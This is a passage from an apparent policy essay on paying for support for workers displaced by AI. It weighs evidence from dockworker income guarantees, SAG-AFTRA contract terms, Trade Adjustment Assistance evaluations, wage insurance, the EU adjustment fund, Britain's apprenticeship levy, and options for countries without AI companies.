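Dockworkers without enough work had a separate guaranteed annual income plan, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *North Atlantic Longshoremen, 1934-71* (1972) lists alongside their welfare and insurance plans. In New York, employers guaranteed regular dockworkers 1,600 paid hours a year from 1966 and later raised this to 2,080, a full year's work. In return, the union accepted smaller gangs. The guarantee covered men who were already regulars, so it didn't help young people who would once have found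 work on the docks. Dock jobs in the port fell sharply over the following decades.

Both unions could decide who qualified because they had membership lists, and they could win the money because they could stop production. Record companies needed musicians, and ships needed dockworkers even to lift containers, but clerks whom AI has replaced can't stop production by striking.

### Synthetic performers in the actors' contract

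Actors are in a stronger position than clerks. Before their 2026 negotiations, their union, SAG-AFTRA, floated a fee on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that don't copy a particular actor. The trade press called it the "Tilly tax", after an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood. The reported terms of the final contract include no such fee. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, the studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". A producer may use a synthetic performer only if it adds "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, and an arbitrator can decide disputes (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*).

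The studios agreed to raise their pension contributions by one percentage point, but these contributions are based on actors' pay, so they would fall if synthetic performers replaced actors.

The union's 2025 commercials contract does include a charge for using a digital replica of an actor to generate a performance. According to SAG-AFTRA, it is one and a half times the normal session fee, plus any other fees due. The money goes to the actor whose likeness the advertiser uses, so no one has to determine who lost work. The charge does not compensate an actor who would have won the part in an audition.

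### What retraining and adjustment aid have achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest large programme to what most people have in mind for workers displaced by AI. Workers who qualified could get free training and extended unemployment benefit while they studied. For decades most evaluations found little gain.

The most cited evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor. It compared TAA participants with similar unemployed people who did not take part. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but this did not make up for the time they had spent out of work while training. The researchers estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation paper *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used this evaluation to argue that Congress should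 let the programme expire.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found a more favourable result using a better comparison. The Department of Labor assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more than others, so workers laid off from the same industry could have different chances of getting help largely by luck. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in Census Bureau records. Those who took up the aid gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained.

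The gain came in the earlier years and had disappeared by the tenth, and Hyman thinks this is because the new skills became obsolete. He put the annual return on the programme's costs at between 0% and 9.1%, a range he considers conservative. At 0%, the extra earnings only just cover the costs. His method measures the effect on borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered, and does not capture the extra layoffs companies make because they know TAA will support the workers.

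Both studies could be roughly right. Mathematica followed people for only four years, many of whom finished their courses during the 2008–09 recession, while Hyman could see what happened afterwards. Mathematica's participants may also have differed from the comparison group in ways its data did not show. Hyman's evidence seems stronger, but he leaves open whether it applies to automation. Two years of training is a riskier investment if AI may be able to do the same work by the time the training ends.

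Even on Hyman's figures, two years of training and benefits would cost about $50,000 per person, more than twice the cost of half a year's benefit under Kelly's plan. He gives average costs of $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for benefits. At $50,000 each, $3 billion would pay for about 60,000 people.

TAA's larger failure was that it reached too few workers. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Many other displaced workers went onto disability benefits instead. In the 2004 election, the governing party lost more support in places that had lost jobs to foreign competition, and the effect was larger where officials had refused aid to more workers. An AI fund that turned most applicants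 away could do more political harm than having no fund.

TAA also had a smaller scheme, wage insurance, for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It covered half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk who went from $62,400 a year to $45,000 would receive $8,700 in the first year. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just over and just under 50, and found that eligibility raised the chance of being employed during the first two years and added about $18,000 to earnings over four. They estimated that the scheme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

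The European Union has had its own version, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, since 2007. Member states apply to it after large redundancies, and it pays part of the cost of training, job-search help and allowances. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2013 that approval took 41 weeks on average, and that a third of the money went on income support that member states would have paid anyway. The European Commission reports that around half or more of the participants found new work, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have done so without the fund.

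Since 2021, the EU fund has covered redundancies from any major restructuring, including automation, so applicants no longer need to trace them to globalisation. It generally requires at least 200 redundancies, down from 1,000 at the start. These changes bring the fund most of the way towards what Leibenluft advised, but the threshold still suits factory closures better than AI, which may remove two jobs from each of a hundred offices.

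### Who gets the training under an employer levy

A training levy doesn't require anyone to identify displaced workers, because employers choose whom to train. Since April 2017, British employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million have paid 0.5% of the excess, so an employer with a £10 million pay bill owes £35,000 a year. In England the money goes into an account that the employer can spend on apprenticeship training, and unspent funds expire after a set period.

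The levy was supposed to increase training, especially for young people starting out. But apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016/17 to 376,000 the following year, and were around 340,000 in 2023/24. Over the same seven years, starts on higher-level apprenticeships, equivalent to at least the first years of university, rose from about 37,000 to more than 120,000, while starts by people under 19 fell by more than a third.

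The National Audit Office warned in 2019 that some employers were using the levy to replace training they had previously paid for, such as graduate accountancy schemes and advanced management courses. This made sense for the employers, since the money would otherwise expire and they most wanted to keep their managers. The government has since stopped funding most master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over.

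These figures don't isolate the levy's effect, because the government also changed the rules on how long and demanding apprenticeships had to be. But the shift towards well-qualified staff is what one would expect from the incentives. An AI training levy on the same model would probably pay for courses in using AI for workers companies intended to keep. Displaced workers would have no employer whose levy account could fund their training.

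Funds run jointly by unions and employers have done better at reaching workers who were leaving. In the 1960s the meatpacking company Armour set up an automation fund through collective bargaining. Leibenluft describes how its managers learned from early failures and combined retraining with help moving to other towns. The fund did not prevent the hardship that followed plant closures, but it adjusted much faster than Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did.

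### Jobs, benefits or courses

The American bills would spend money raised from AI on public jobs, longer or higher unemployment benefits, and training. The evidence suggests that each works under different conditions.

Public jobs, the main use of the money in Casar's bill, largely solve the problem of deciding who qualifies. Someone who still has a good job is unlikely to apply for one that pays an ordinary wage, so officials don't need to know why an applicant is out of work. Casar compares funding only retraining during mass unemployment to offering "swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic", because retraining helps only if there are jobs to train for. His argument is strong if AI eliminates jobs faster than the economy creates them.

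The argument is weaker while employers are still hiring. In 2018, Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that public-sector jobs generally did little to help participants find ordinary jobs afterwards. Public-sector jobs also cost more than benefits. At $20 an hour, a 30-hour job costs $31,200 a year before the health insurance that Casar's bill would require. A laid-off accountant may also be a poor fit for child care, one of the fields the bill would fund.

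Unemployment benefit is quicker, because the states already run the system. It lets people pay the rent while they look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one. The usual objection is that higher or longer payments lead people to search less, and most studies find that longer benefits lengthen unemployment somewhat. Hyman found no sign that TAA's support delayed job searches, though he attributed the lasting gains to the training, not the payments. Kelly's 75% for 26 weeks would protect people well against a short gap between jobs.

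Most of what displaced workers lose comes later, in jobs that pay less than the old one, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Ordinary unemployment benefit stops when the new job starts, so it doesn't cover this loss. Wage insurance would cover part of it and reward people for going back to work, at a cost of at most $10,000 a person under the Trade Adjustment Assistance rules. None of the main AI bills makes it a central use of the money, which is surprising given how well it performed. Wage insurance would not help someone who can't find any job.

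Training has the widest range of results. Leibenluft thinks the best model is sectoral training, in which providers work with employers in an industry short of staff, teach what those employers need and help trainees find a job there. Research has found large and lasting gains for participants. These programmes are expensive and focus on industries with many vacancies, which may be scarce in office work. Job-search help costs much less and has a good record, so it makes sense to offer it to everyone first.

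Weinberg's plan to collect the money first and choose its use later makes sense for retraining courses, since a plan written in 2026 could prepare people for jobs that AI does by 2028. But cash support doesn't depend on predicting which jobs will disappear, and a state agency needs time to prepare to pay it. New York added a checkbox to layoff notices asking whether AI or other automation was a cause, and officials did not get a clear answer.

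### A dedicated levy or general taxation

The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a good argument for a dedicated source of money. The programme depended on Congress renewing it, usually as part of a bargain over a trade agreement. When the politics of trade changed, Congress let it lapse in 2022, and since then it has served only workers approved earlier. The Trade Act of 1974 created a trust fund that was meant to grow with imports, but no government ever put it into effect.

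The United States has had a dedicated levy for unemployed workers since the 1930s. Employers pay a payroll tax for unemployment insurance, at rates that generally rise if they lay off more people. The money goes into state trust funds, and a state that runs out can borrow from the federal government. Workers who meet the conditions have a legal right to the benefit even when the fund is empty. That right and the states' ability to borrow protect workers more than the earmark does.

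An AI levy would lack the other strength of unemployment insurance, a base that covers almost every employer. It would fall on the sales of a few companies, and those sales may drop just when job losses rise, for instance if a recession leads businesses to cut spending on both software and staff. General taxation spreads the cost of helping people across the whole economy, including the profits of the insurer that saved money by replacing its clerks and the incomes of its shareholders.

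The political case for a levy is easier to make than the economic one. Voters may accept a tax on AI companies more readily than a rise in income tax, and a levy gives some return to people who see the technology as a threat. The danger is that the levy's income will determine the size of the benefit, so that a worker laid off in a year when the levy raises little gets less than one laid off when it raises more. A government could avoid this by setting the benefit in law, paying it from the general budget and treating the levy as a contribution to the cost. If job losses were large, it would then need to find most of the money elsewhere.

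### Workers in countries without an AI company

A country that only buys AI can still charge a levy on sales to its own customers and spend the money on its own workers. The levy would raise little, perhaps $65 million a year even for a fairly large buyer. A country with a working unemployment insurance system could add the money to that system.

A levy on local sales misses some of the worst-affected countries. The Philippines has well over a million people working in call centres and other outsourced services, mostly for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces its agents in Manila with AI, it buys the AI in the United States, so the sale would be subject to an American levy but not a Philippine one. The Philippines could charge the outsourcing companies that buy AI themselves, but that would make their services more expensive than those of competitors in India.

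The American bills would not send money to the agents in Manila either. A shared fund could pay across a border, and there are precedents. The musicians' fund paid for concerts in Canada as well as the United States, because the same union represented musicians in both. The European adjustment fund uses the EU's common budget, so a country can receive help without having taxed whatever caused the redundancies. The Philippines and the United States have neither a common union nor a common budget, so sharing the money would need a treaty or a voluntary grant.

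Poorer countries would also find it harder to pay displaced workers. The International Labour Organization estimates that only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receives a cash benefit, and many workers have no formal employer who could confirm a layoff. During the pandemic in 2020, Togo sent informal workers about $20 a month by mobile phone, using the occupations recorded on its voter register to decide who qualified. The payments were quick and required no layoff notice, but anyone who had changed jobs since registering could be misclassified.
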